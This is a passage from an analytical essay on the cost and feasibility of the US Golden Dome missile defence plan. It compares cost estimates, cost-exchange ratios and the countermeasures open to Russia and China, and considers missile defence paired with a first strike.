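In August Guetlein announced that all 12 had passed the first milestone, but at the end of November Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut five of them from parts of the contest for performing too poorly at that stage. SpaceX lost its place in the software group but is still competing to build hardware (CNA, *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). Booz Allen Hamilton, which had proposed the Brilliant Swarms constellation, lost its place among the companies developing ways to fire interceptors from spacecraft.

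Funding is less certain than the schedule implies. In 2025 Congress provided nearly $25 billion through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million through the regular budget. The Senate majority leader indicated in September that the $17.1 billion was unlikely to be approved. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that in November Senate appropriators offered $9.4 billion through regular accounts and called for an independent cost estimate. The programme's deputy director said the delay was no concern because the 2025 money was already under contract, but Guetlein had warned in August that the funding dispute put the programme at risk.

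Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have voiced doubts about the cost of Golden Dome and the need for it, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with the orbital interceptors unless they are affordable.

### The Congressional Budget Office's estimate

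The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, published an estimate in May 2026 for a system with the abilities that Trump's order describes. It came to about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars to develop, build and run for 20 years. The Pentagon had not released its design, so the Office drew up its own, with four layers of interceptors:

- 7,800 interceptors in orbit, for the boost phase.
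- An upper layer of long-range interceptors at three sites on the ground, among them the existing field in Alaska.
- A lower layer, also covering wide areas from the ground.
- Regional batteries that give the whole country some terminal defence.

New satellites would track missiles, and each layer could fight alone if it lost contact with national command.

The orbital layer accounts for $743 billion of the total, with $723 billion to develop and buy the satellites and $1 billion a year to operate them over 20 years. According to the reasoning quoted in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the constellation is large enough to engage ten ICBMs launched almost together, with two shots at each, so 20 interceptors must always be within reach. Since the satellites last about five years, keeping 7,800 in orbit for two decades takes about 30,000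 of them, at an average of $22 million each.

The Office assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, well below today's, because it expects SpaceX's Starship or similar rockets to achieve it. At that price, launches make up less than 5 percent of the orbital layer's $743 billion cost. If the Office is right about the satellites, even free launches would save less than $40 billion. This weakens a common argument for reviving orbital defence, that cheap rockets have removed the main obstacle.

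The Office considered ten missiles representative of what a regional adversary such as North Korea could launch. It concluded that the system "would not be an impenetrable shield" against Russia or China, and that either country could overwhelm it with its current nuclear forces. They might still build more missiles to make sure they keep that ability.

Guetlein's answer to such figures, as quoted by the Reagan Foundation, is that "they're not estimating what I'm building". The Office confirms this. David Mosher, its director of national security analysis, told senators in September that it had not priced the Pentagon's system and that a smaller one could cost less, MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports. He had said in August that the Pentagon refused the Office's requests for briefings. The $185 billion and $1.2 trillion figures are therefore for different systems. Unless other parts of the defence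 budget pay for much of the work, $185 billion would buy a system well short of what the 2025 order calls for.

### Harrison's range

In September 2025, Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used prices for interceptors, radars, aircraft and satellites to estimate the cost of six example systems. He opened his model to reporters and invited sceptics to enter their own numbers, according to Erwin (2025), *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock*. Small changes in coverage, the number of threats or resilience could move the total "by hundreds of billions of dollars", according to the study as quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *American Enterprise Institute report warns Golden Dome missile defence project could cost*.

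| System | Estimated cost | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Golden Dome plan | $185 billion over 10 years | Decapitation and small states by 2028, more by 2035 |
| Harrison, a cheaper option | $252 billion over 20 years | Includes additional Patriot defences |
| Harrison, limited orbital layer | $471 billion over 20 years | Up to five ballistic missiles, plus improved ground and sea defences |
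| Congressional Budget Office | $1.2 trillion over 20 years | Ten ICBMs in boost phase, with three layers on the ground |
| Harrison, "robust all-threat defense" | $3.6 trillion over 20 years | The strongest shield against all types of missile and aircraft |

The two middle options come from Briefly's *Trump's Golden Dome will cost 10 to 100 times more*. Harrison's most expensive system would still not provide complete protection, and his estimates go higher than $3.6 trillion. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that he priced an expansive orbital layer alone at more than $6 trillion.

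Harrison and the Congressional Budget Office separately agree that a defence against a handful of missiles costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the cost rises steeply with the size of the attack.

### Ten more missiles

These estimates give a cost ratio for the orbital layer. Suppose a rival adds ten ICBMs to the ten that the Congressional Budget Office's constellation can engage, bases them near the others and would fire all 20 together. The defender then needs a second constellation of the same size. With no new development work, that means another 30,000 satellites over 20 years at $22 million each, or $660 billion. At a generous guess of $500 million per missile, the rival pays $5 billion, so the ratio is about 130 to 1.

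Defence costs more than attack almost regardless of the missile's price, because each ICBM would have to cost $66 billion for the two sides to spend the same. This assumes that the rival concentrates its missiles, since interceptors over another part of the world would be free to deal with ten missiles launched there. The rival can concentrate them by building new silos beside old ones.

The price of the interceptor matters much more, and here estimates differ widely:

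- Brilliant Pebbles would have cost about $1.3 million each in today's money for the weapon and its housing, according to figures that government auditors published in 1991.
- Booz Allen's proposal of 2025 works out at about $12 million each, with development included.
- The Congressional Budget Office's average is $22 million.
- The kill vehicle of the present ground-based interceptor cost about $60 million in today's money, without its rocket, though the Pentagon bought few of them.

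Lair and colleagues deliberately chose the lowest figure and added launches at $74 million each, SpaceX's current list price for a Falcon 9. With those inputs, putting 27,000 interceptors over the 110 Chinese silos at Hami costs about $118 billion. Replacing the satellites every five years brings the total to about $470 billion over 20 years, or $4.3 billion per silo. With one shot at each missile, defence costs about 9 times as much as attack, and with two shots it costs 17 times as much. At the Congressional Budget Office's launch price, the same constellation would have a one-shot ratio of about 3 to 1.

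One estimate in their paper looks far more favourable, at only about $4 billion to cover Russia's new Sarmat missiles with two interceptors each. That can't be right on their own assumptions, since the roughly 5,300 interceptors would cost $6.9 billion before launch and about $23 billion including launch.

The same arithmetic explains why Canavan and Teller could claim in 1990 that their defence passed Nitze's third test. With 600 seconds for an engagement, they needed about 11 pebbles in orbit for each missile. At the time, the programme's designers expected a pebble to cost $1.1 million to $1.4 million, so the pebbles needed to counter an SS-18 with ten warheads would have cost $12 million to $15 million. With the SS-18's real burn time, the defence would have needed 74 pebbles per missile, at a cost of $80 million to $100 million before launches and replacements. A heavy missile with ten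 warheads might have cost more than that. The claim was reasonable for the Soviet Union's slowest missiles but much weaker for its newer ones.

### When a bad ratio might not matter

A rich state can afford to spend more on defence than a poorer opponent spends on attack. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, so if both countries devoted the same share of output to the contest, the US could keep up as long as defence cost less than 15 times as much as attack. It could keep up with North Korea at a far higher ratio. China's economy is much closer in size to that of the US, so even a ratio of 3 would be a serious handicap.

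If defence costs 130 times as much as attack, the United States would lose such a race against Russia too. Extending the Congressional Budget Office's orbital layer from stopping 10 missiles to stopping 110 would cost roughly $330 billion a year, about 1 percent of US output, and governments have spent more than that in wartime. But the larger layer would defend against only one Chinese missile field, and China could build another for about $55 billion in total over the same period.

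In *A Curious Criterion*, Costlow (2022) disputes the test that missile defence should cost less than the attack it stops. He worked on missile defence policy at the Pentagon before joining the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours a stronger nuclear posture. He argues that no other major weapon has to pass this test. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it would cost far less, but the United States has not treated that as a sufficient reason to stop building carriers. The test also depends on a rival knowing the true cost ratio, wanting to spend the money and having it. North Korea, at least, might not meet all three conditions.

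Costlow argues that the cost of a defence should be compared with the value of what it protects. If the United States stopped ten North Korean warheads on their way to its cities, nobody would complain that the interceptors cost more than the missiles. A rough calculation supports him. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, near the value that US regulators use, a warhead that kills a million people does $10 trillion of damage, and ten do $100 trillion. A perfect orbital layer at $743 billion would be worth its price if the chance of such an attack over 20 years were above about 0.7 percent. However, a cheaper ground-based defence might stop the same attack, and the calculation assumes that North Korea would not respond by building more missiles.

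Costlow's argument is convincing for a country that wants to limit damage, but much less so for one that wants to coerce a nuclear rival. The rival only has to keep enough warheads that will get through the defence, and the cost ratio measures how cheaply it can do so. Costlow says the weight given to cost should depend on the objective. If the objective is leverage over Russia or China, cost deserves a great deal of weight.

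He also suggests that a defence able to stop 200 missiles would be valuable even at a bad cost ratio, because an attacker would have to launch more than 200 to get through. A launch that large could look like an all-out first strike and provoke a matching response. As with Canavan's limited defence, this system would remove a rival's threats of smaller strikes but not its main deterrent.

The ratio could also reverse if interceptors became cheap enough. In the Hami case, the defender needs about 250 interceptors in orbit for each silo, or 1,000 over 20 years. To match a $500 million missile, each interceptor would have to cost $500,000, including launch. Launching a 715-kilogram satellite would take about $360,000 of that, even at $500 per kilogram. That leaves $140,000 for the rocket, kill vehicle and spacecraft, about a ninth of the lowest estimate for them.

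The target is closer if the interceptors are as light as Canavan thought possible. At 6 kilometres per second, the defender needs only about 450 per silo over 20 years, and at 60 kilograms each, including housing, they would cost almost nothing to launch. If each cost $1.3 million, the ratio would be about 1.2 to 1, and a modest fall in price would make it favour the defender. Someone who expects AI to transform manufacturing could find such a fall plausible. But this result depends on several favourable guesses, including a weapon far lighter than any Wright could assemble from existing parts, an expensive enemy missile and a single shot that never misses. It also assumes that the missiles at Hami burn for 190 seconds. If China replaced them with missiles that burned for 100 seconds, the defender would need about five times as many interceptors and the ratio would rise to about 6 to 1.

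## How rivals restore their ability to retaliate

Besides building faster-burning missiles, China or any other rival can respond to a missile defence by firing more than the defence can stop, using weapons that avoid it, or attacking it directly. Governments have worked on all of these since the 1960s, and those programmes give a fair idea of how long each response takes.

### More targets than the shield can handle

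The quickest response is to launch more warheads at once. Russia could start loading stored warheads within days, while China would have to make more first, but neither would need many more. Moric (2025), in *Dome of Delusion*, supposes a US defence that stops 90 percent of incoming warheads, a rate no national defence has come near. Even then, at least 60 Chinese or 150 Russian warheads would hit the United States in a major attack.

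A rival can also add targets without adding warheads. Lair and colleagues suggest countering orbital interceptors with cheap, unarmed ICBMs with crude guidance, because the defender has to fire at a rising missile before it can tell what the missile carries. China might regularly launch research rockets whose exhaust looks like a DF-31's, to make an automatic defence use up its interceptors in peacetime. Having a person decide whether to fire would prevent that, but a defence with a 15-second release time doesn't leave enough time for a human decision.

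In the 1980s, Soviet engineers considered a more elaborate method, which was to replace the second stage of their heaviest missile, the SS-18, with eight small ones, so that a defender would face eight rising targets soon after launch. They expected no significant loss of payload. Podvig reconstructs this plan in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* from the papers of a Communist Party adviser on the arms industry.

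An attacker can also time its launches to exploit the gap that interceptors leave when they fire, which moves along their orbit. Lair and colleagues describe a state that launches its silo missiles first and then fires mobile missiles, stationed further along the orbit's path, through the gap. They concede that a constellation with several orbital tracks could guard against this.

### Weapons that avoid the interceptors

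Rivals can shorten their missiles' burn time with a modest increase in weight or loss of payload. Garwin estimated that a solid-fuel missile with a 100-second burn would weigh only about 5 percent more than a slower one. A report to an early panel on Reagan's programme estimated that a 60-second burn was possible with a loss of less than a fifth of the payload. By the formula used earlier for Hami, a 60-second burn would raise the number of interceptors needed from 27,000 to about 575,000. The real number would be higher still, because an interceptor needs about 40 seconds to reach full speed and would have only 30. No state is known to have a missile that burns this quickly, but Russia designed the Topol-M to burn much faster than its predecessor, the SS-25.

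Missile builders can also give each warhead its own small rocket stage instead of putting them all on one bus. An interceptor that arrives after the main engines stop can then destroy at most one warhead. Russia tested this arrangement on a Topol-M in 2017, and some analysts think China's new DF-61 uses it.

A glide vehicle rides up on an ordinary booster, drops back into the upper atmosphere and glides to its target, steering on the way. Interceptors that work only in space cannot follow it there, and ground radars see it late. A radar on the ground can see an object at height h out to about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. A warhead 1,200 kilometres up, near the top of an ICBM's path, comes into view roughly 4,000 kilometres away, but a glider 50 kilometres up comes into view only 800 kilometres away. At 20 times the speed of sound, the speed Russia claims for its Avangard glider,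 it would cover that distance in about two minutes.

According to Deaile's *Missile Defense Reimagined*, existing US satellites can detect the launch of a hypersonic glider but cannot reliably track its glide, and continuous coverage would take dozens if not hundreds of new satellites in low orbit. Moric gives 2035 as the expected date for the first US interceptor designed for the glide phase.

Russia also intends its new heavy missile, Sarmat, to be able to fly over the South Pole, away from most US radars and interceptors. That route from its silos to the central United States is about 30,000 kilometres, and Putin has claimed a range of more than 35,000, according to the Ukrainian news site NV. China has tested a related system, fractional orbital bombardment, in which a rocket puts a weapon into low orbit and brings it down before it completes a circuit. The weapon can approach from any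 direction, and the defender cannot be sure of the target until the weapon starts to descend.

Gliders, missiles sent over southern routes and fractional orbital weapons all launch on rockets that burn as brightly as any other, so interceptors in orbit would have the same chance against them during the boost phase as against other missiles. This advantage gives Russia and China more reason to fear an orbital layer than a larger version of the present ground-based system.

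Cruise missiles and torpedoes do not have this weakness. By the same formula, a ground radar can detect a cruise missile flying at 50 metres from only about 25 kilometres away. The defender therefore needs radars on aircraft or in space, and fighters ready to take off. A former head of the US command responsible for homeland defence has warned that it does not keep enough aircraft on alert for a large, sudden attack.

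Russia's Burevestnik takes this approach to an extreme. It is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, and TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces* (2026) reports that it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in October 2025, or about 930 kilometres an hour, the speed of an airliner. Podvig told The Kyiv Independent, in *From Poseidon to Kinzhal* (2025), that a defender would have time to find and shoot down a missile that stays in the air so long. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant for coastal cities, travels at around 100 kilometres an hour and would need two and a half days to cover 6,000 kilometres. Neither would be much use in a surprise attack. The delay hardly matters for retaliation, because a leader who expects to lose New York in a few days has almost as much reason for caution as one who expects to lose it in half an hour.

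Russian claims about these weapons deserve skepticism. Moscow called its air-launched Kinzhal missile impossible to intercept, but Ukraine has since reported intercepting several, according to the Romanian outlet Digi24's *Amenințări și teste eșuate* (2026). Nobody outside Russia has confirmed how Avangard performs.

### Attacking the defence

Lair and colleagues cite a Livermore estimate that the ratio of the defender's costs to the attacker's is 40 to 1. It comes from Speed (1990), *ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles* (ASATs are anti-satellite weapons). To get its missiles through, an attacker only has to destroy the interceptors within reach at that moment. If a satellite costs S, an anti-satellite missile costs A, and a fraction β of the constellation is within reach, the ratio is S / (β × A). Speed assumed $2 million for a satellite, $0.5 million for a missile and one interceptor in ten within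 reach, which gives 2 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 40. If the interceptors had to hit Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning, he expected only 1 or 2 percent to be within reach, which would raise the ratio to between 200 and 400.

The prices were optimistic, and the calculation assumes that every shot hits, but the result depends mostly on β. At Hami, about one interceptor in 248 is within reach, so the two sides would spend the same only if an anti-satellite missile cost 248 times as much as a satellite. At the Congressional Budget Office's price of $22 million per satellite, each missile would have to cost $5.5 billion.

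Speed also examined decoys, manoeuvres and escort rockets as ways to protect the satellites. If a satellite released 30 convincing decoys as soon as it detected an attack, a single missile would have about a 3 percent chance of choosing the satellite. Even so, he found no defence that was clearly worth its cost. Canavan's *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability* argued instead that such countermeasures reduced the danger from these missiles. Canavan is right that decoys would make the attacker's job much harder, since it would have only minutes to tell them from the satellite. But the attacker's cost advantage is large enough that it could afford many wasted shots. At Hami, if a missile cost as much as a satellite, each satellite would need roughly 250 convincing decoys to cancel that advantage, even if the decoys were free.

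Coordination may be the attacker's bigger problem. To clear the way for 110 missiles, China would have to destroy about 110 interceptors almost simultaneously, then launch within about 200 seconds, before others took their place. Russia and China have tested anti-satellite weapons only against single satellites. But the Soviet Union considered a system of about the size needed. Its Naryad-V project would have put anti-satellite interceptors on SS-19 missiles in ordinary silos, and planners discussed as many as a hundred.

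Ground-based lasers can blind a satellite's sensors without destroying the satellite. Russia built its Peresvet laser to stop reconnaissance satellites from watching its mobile missiles, and had deployed it with five missile divisions by the end of 2019. China has fixed laser sites and probably a mobile system. Lair and colleagues think both countries could use these lasers against early-warning satellites or interceptors.

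A nuclear explosion in orbit would affect far more satellites at once. The head of US Space Command has estimated that one could disable about a third of all satellites in low orbit (The Irish Times, *‘Pearl Harbor in space’*, 2026). In November 2026 German media reported an intelligence assessment that Russia planned to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the claims unfounded (Cook, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, 2026). North Korea could try something similar. In February 2026 its ruling party listed "special assets for attacking adversary satellites" among its goals, and Lair and colleagues would not be surprised if these included a nuclear-armed missile.

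A constellation of interceptors might survive better than ordinary satellites, because its builders would expect such an attack. Speed estimated that a 200-kiloton explosion would destroy a shielded interceptor only within 11 kilometres. The 27,000 interceptors in the Hami example would be about 110 kilometres apart on average, so the explosion would directly destroy one at most. It would also leave radiation in the surrounding space that keeps damaging electronics, and shielding against that adds weight. The attacker would damage many of its own satellites too, which gives it a reason to save this weapon for a war in which everything else is already at risk.

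The ground-based layers depend on a few large, fixed radars. Russian submarines carry accurate long-range cruise missiles, both conventional and nuclear. A successful strike on the radars in Alaska and California would badly weaken the midcourse defence before the first ICBM warhead arrived.

### The Moscow defence and two Western responses

The Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow in the 1960s, and the United States responded out of proportion to them. Sankaran (2025), in *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*, describes how Pentagon planners prepared for a "greater than expected" threat, meaning a Soviet defence stronger than the highest intelligence estimates. By the late 1960s the United States had enough weapons to destroy half the Soviet population and 80 percent of Soviet industry, although the Pentagon thought a fifth of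 the population and half of industry sufficient for deterrence. In 1968 its research director, John Foster, told the Senate that the country had acquired missiles with several warheads to stay ahead of anything the Soviets might do.

Sankaran's own theory gives reason to question this explanation. He argues that engineers and military services often develop weapons for their own reasons and then cite a foreign threat to justify them, and Foster's testimony may be an example. The United States also kept deploying multiple warheads after the 1972 treaty limited the Soviet defence to a small system, and the extra warheads were useful for attacking Soviet silos. The Moscow defence probably helped start the programme, but it does not explain why the programme continued.

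Britain had only a few submarines with Polaris missiles, and its government wanted to be sure of destroying Moscow. In the 1970s its engineers replaced one of the three warheads on each missile with decoys and made the other two more resistant to nuclear explosions. Francis Pym, the defence secretary, revealed the project, called Chevaline, to Parliament in 1980 and put its cost at about £1 billion. It entered service in 1982. There is little doubt about why Britain built it, because its only purpose was to get past the Moscow defence. Chevaline also shows that even a small defence can be expensive for a medium-sized power. Britain worked for about a decade and gave up a third of the warheads on its missiles to counter a few dozen Soviet interceptors.

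### The Soviet response to Reagan

The Soviet Union first planned to copy the Americans. In July 1985, a little over two years after Reagan announced his missile defence programme, the Soviet government approved research on ground-based and orbital defences, meant to allow a decision on deployment by 1995. Podvig found that most of the projects already existed and that the arms industry used the American programme to win money for them. The most ambitious spacecraft, a test model for an orbital laser, fell back to Earth in May 1987 because of a software error.

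By then the leadership preferred cheaper measures. Two days after the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American defence. The resulting plans, ready by July 1987, relied mostly on proven technology and included faster-burning engines, missiles that rotated to spread a laser's heat, gliding warheads and anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union could build the changes to its missiles into the next generation, due in the mid-1990s, and a commission led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov did not expect even prototype laser or particle-beam weapons before about 2000. Soviet leaders could therefore expect to have their countermeasures ready before the defence was. Podvig argues that this confidence helped them to drop their objections and negotiate cuts in missiles.

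Reagan's programme sped up Soviet work that was already under way and gave the industry a better argument for it. Podvig's documents do not support some writers' claim that the programme exhausted the Soviet economy, since the expensive projects were older than the programme and most of the new ones never got beyond paper. The countermeasures outlived the programme that had prompted them. Soviet engineers flew a glider called Albatros twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, this time in response to President George W. Bush's defences.

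### Russia and China after 2002

Putin presented six new weapons in 2018 and linked them to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. TASS reports that work on the Burevestnik cruise missile began after the US announced its withdrawal in December 2001. The link is weaker for the others. The Avangard glide vehicle, on duty since 2019 according to the Moscow channel TV Centre, is widely regarded as a descendant of Albatros, a Soviet project begun in 1987.

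Sarmat would probably exist without American missile defence, because Russia needed to replace its heavy missiles. Soha's *Tên lửa đạn đạo liên lục địa Sarmat* (2026), a Vietnamese report, notes that Russia has kept its liquid-fuel missiles in service more than 20 years beyond their intended lives. Russia may have political motives too. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told The Kyiv Independent that Putin publicises such weapons to frighten Western governments over Ukraine. Burevestnik and Poseidon are most clearly connected to missile defence, since Burevestnik's unlimited range and Poseidon's undersea route add little for a country whose ordinary missiles already get through.

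Russia's Sarmat missile shows how long such weapons can take to deploy. In 2021 the commander of Russia's missile forces promised to deploy it by the end of 2022. It flew successfully in April 2022, destroyed its silo in September 2024, failed again in November 2025 and succeeded in May 2026. This record is disputed, as Digi24 counts four failures in five tests. In November 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies published satellite images that suggest Russia has begun loading a Sarmat into a silo near Uzhur in Siberia. Putin said in May that two other weapons, Burevestnik and Poseidon, were in the final stage of development.

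China's motives are harder to establish. In 2021 analysts discovered its new silo fields at Hami, Yumen and Hanggin Banner, the last with 90 silos. Beijing protested in 2016 against Washington's decision to deploy THAAD in South Korea, and the Pentagon wrote in 2022 that Chinese leaders feared an American breakthrough in missile defence. But Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, has argued that China built the fields to upset American force planning by giving the United States hundreds more targets to cover. Even Moric, a strong critic of missile defence, says that American defences are "not the only reason" for the Russian and Chinese build-ups and also serve as a pretext.

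The dates are consistent with missile defence being only one of several reasons for China's new silos. The silos were discovered in 2021, 17 years after the United States put its first ground-based interceptors on duty and four years before Trump ordered Golden Dome. Fear of a future shield may still have contributed, since cautious planners prepare for the worst case, as the Americans did in the 1960s. China's fractional-orbit test is better evidence of concern about defences, because that weapon has few uses other than evading them.

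Whatever led Russia and China to build these weapons, both now have a stock of countermeasures and experienced engineers. A state that hoped to coerce them with a new shield would face these from the shield's first day.

### Which side is faster

The dates below come mainly from Podvig and Moric, and those for unfinished American systems are officially planned dates. The dates mark different stages of development, so the durations are approximate.

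| Programme | Begun | In service | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence: Moscow's A-135 | 1978 | 1990–92 | 12–14 years |
| Defence: US Next Generation Interceptor | 2021 | 2030 (planned) | 9 years |
| Defence: Golden Dome, second stage | 2025 | 2035 (planned) | 10 years |
| Response: loading stored Russian warheads | – | – | Days to several years |
| Response: Soviet IS-MU anti-satellite weapon | 1984 or earlier | 1991 | At least 7 years |
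| Response: Topol-M missile | 1989 | 1997 | 8 years |
| Response: Chevaline | Early 1970s | 1982 | About 10 years |
| Response: China's silo fields | 2021 or earlier | Partly armed in 2026 | More than 5 years |
| Response: Albatros, then Avangard | 1987 | 2019 | 32 years |
| Response: Burevestnik | After 2001 | Not yet | More than 20 years |

A new countermeasure takes about as long to develop as a new defence, and exotic countermeasures take far longer. A defender could sometimes finish first if both sides started from nothing on the same day, but in practice the rival does not start from nothing, and it can add warheads while its engineers work on better countermeasures.

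China's silo construction suggests how fast a defender would have to add interceptors. If China built all 320 silos in the five years after 2021, it added 64 a year, and it may have built them faster. Countering 64 new silos a year beside those at Hami would take about 16,000 more interceptors in orbit every year, or some 650 Falcon 9 launches, not counting replacements. The United States had 44 ground-based interceptors at the start of those five years and still has 44.

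A defender has the best chance against a small arsenal. North Korea has about 60 warheads and, unlike Russia, does not have thousands more in storage. If the United States could add effective interceptors within two or three years, it might stay ahead of North Korean warhead production for some time, although decoys or a nuclear burst in space could still undo this advantage. China has made half of the warheads for its new silos, and a defender would have years rather than decades to act before China made the rest.

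A defender could not hide thousands of satellites, but it might surprise its rivals by secretly improving the sensors and software of interceptors it already had. Sankaran writes that Russia and China worry about something similar, because the United States is accumulating ships, radars and interceptors for regional defence that it could quickly turn to defending its own territory. If a defender suddenly solved the decoy problem, its rivals would have no warning time. Even then, it would need enough interceptors in stock. Firing four at each of Russia's roughly 1,600 ballistic missile warheads would take about 6,400 interceptors able to stop an ICBM, and the defender would have to buy them all in advance without prompting Russia to respond.

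## Missile defence combined with a first strike

The calculations so far assume that a rival launches everything it has. A state that attacked its rival's nuclear forces first would need to intercept only the missiles that survived. The best-known version of this argument is Lieber and Press's *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006). They agreed with critics that Russia or China could overwhelm any shield the United States might plausibly build, but thought it would still be valuable as "an adjunct to a U.S. first-strike capability".

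The 44 American interceptors now in silos show why. Suppose again that each has a 55 percent chance of hitting its target and that the attacker uses no decoys. Against 600 warheads, they would stop about 24, and 576 would arrive. Against 30, they would stop about 20. Against ten, the defender could fire four or five interceptors at each warhead and would have a 72 percent chance of stopping them all.

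Chinese analysts worry that American missile defences could intercept the warheads that survive a first strike. In *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (2024), Li Bin and Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University consider a force of 64 interceptors. If four were fired at each warhead, the force could engage only 16 warheads, a tiny share of China's arsenal but perhaps a large share of what a first strike would leave. American assurances that the system is meant for North Korea do little to ease the worry, because interceptors placed to meet North Korean missiles are also well placed to meet Chinese ones.

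### Warheads that survive and get through

The number of warheads that arrive is N × s × l, where N is the rival's arsenal, s is the share that survives the first strike and l is the leakage. The table uses three arsenals, roughly the sizes of North Korea's stockpile, China's stockpile and Russia's deployed force.

| Arsenal | Share surviving | Warheads surviving | Arriving at 10% leakage | Arriving at 50% leakage |
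|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 600 | 5% | 30 | 3 | 15 |
| 600 | 20% | 120 | 12 | 60 |
| 1,700 | 5% | 85 | 8.5 | 42.5 |
| 1,700 | 20% | 340 | 34 | 170 |

A mediocre missile defence combined with a very effective first strike can let through fewer warheads than an excellent defence alone. Without a first strike, a defence that stopped 90 percent of 1,700 warheads would let 170 through. If a first strike had already destroyed 95 percent of them, a defence that stopped only half of the remainder would let through about 43.

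These are averages, and the chance that no warhead arrives can still be small. If each warhead survives and gets through independently of the others, the chance that none arrives in the case most favourable to the attacker is 78 percent for an arsenal of 50 warheads, 5 percent for 600 and practically zero for 1,700.

The formula counts only warheads that reach the defended country. A shield over the American mainland would not stop China's shorter-range mobile missiles from hitting Japan, Taiwan and Guam, or prevent the wider effects of the war. One study found that lost harvests after a regional nuclear war could put a billion people at risk of starvation.

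### Damage limitation is different from escaping deterrence

Damage limitation means reducing the harm a nuclear war would do to one's own country, through attacks on the rival's forces as well as missile defence. The US Army received permission to develop its Nike-Zeus interceptor for this purpose in 1958, according to Sankaran and Fetter. In the most thorough recent treatment, Glaser and Fetter (2016) concluded that the United States should not try to keep the ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack.

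Analysts assessing a first strike combined with missile defence first had to decide how much less damage would count as a meaningful improvement. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, set the Pentagon's Cold War standard for deterrence, which he called "assured destruction". It required destroying about a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. His analysts thought this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. They chose that level because further warheads added little destruction, but they counted mainly blast. Later estimates that included fire found that 40 such weapons could kill a fifth of the US population.

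Glaser and Fetter used a range instead of a single threshold, from ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities to the equivalent of 40 one-megaton weapons on cities. The lower end is so low because the collapse of power, communications and government might do far more harm than the explosions. Ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the largest US cities would stop economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of national output.

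By the lower standard, a first strike combined with a defence that worked as well as the best rows of the table would limit damage from each of the three arsenals, since fewer than ten warheads would arrive. A government would need far better protection than this to stop fearing retaliation. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb onto one of a country's own cities would be "a catastrophic blunder". The average number of arriving warheads is one or fewer only for the smallest arsenal in the table.

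Officials have confused these two standards. Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara, told President Johnson that the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent" if a first strike and missile defences could reduce American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter accept that a war that killed 120 million Americans would be much worse, but reply that it is hard to think of anything a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths and would not do at the risk of 120 million.

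### How much of an arsenal would survive

In 2006, Lieber and Press ran a computer model of a surprise American attack on Russia, using standard unclassified formulas. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian ICBM, missile submarine and bomber base. The result held when they made American weapons 20 percent less accurate and, in a separate test, when they assumed that only 70 percent worked. They warned that a real attack would involve many uncertainties.

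The result depended heavily on Russia's weakness at the time. Russia had 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. They made about two patrols a year, compared with 60 in 1990, and otherwise stayed in port. China had 18 ICBMs, which used liquid fuel and were kept without their warheads fitted. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, and Chen Yali disputed the conclusion in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006).

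Lieber and Press reported that Russia might have as few as 150 ICBMs by 2010, and they doubted that China would have a survivable force within a decade. But Russia now has more than 300 ICBM launchers and China has 475. The United States may have had an opportunity for a successful first strike in 2006, but it has largely disappeared because Russia and China had the time and money to respond.

Lieber and Press returned to the subject in 2017 with an argument about technology that depends less on the state of any one arsenal. States protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them, and having many. Improved accuracy has reduced the value of hardening. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of the study, estimates that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. Greater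 accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller explosions, which would kill fewer civilians and so might make a first strike more tempting.

They argue that hiding has also become harder, because satellites, drones and ground sensors now watch more continuously and computers process the results faster. Their evidence for this is weaker. Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88* that secrecy forced them to rely on Cold War data for submarines, which show how vulnerable submarines once were. Their analysis of mobile missiles covered North Korea's roads, and they acknowledged in a footnote that the result does not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

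In the same summary, however, Lieber and Press expect the most powerful states to be able to keep survivable forces, while weaker states with small arsenals struggle to do so. The trend they describe therefore makes a first strike more plausible against North Korea, but gives less reason to think that Russia or China will lose its deterrent.

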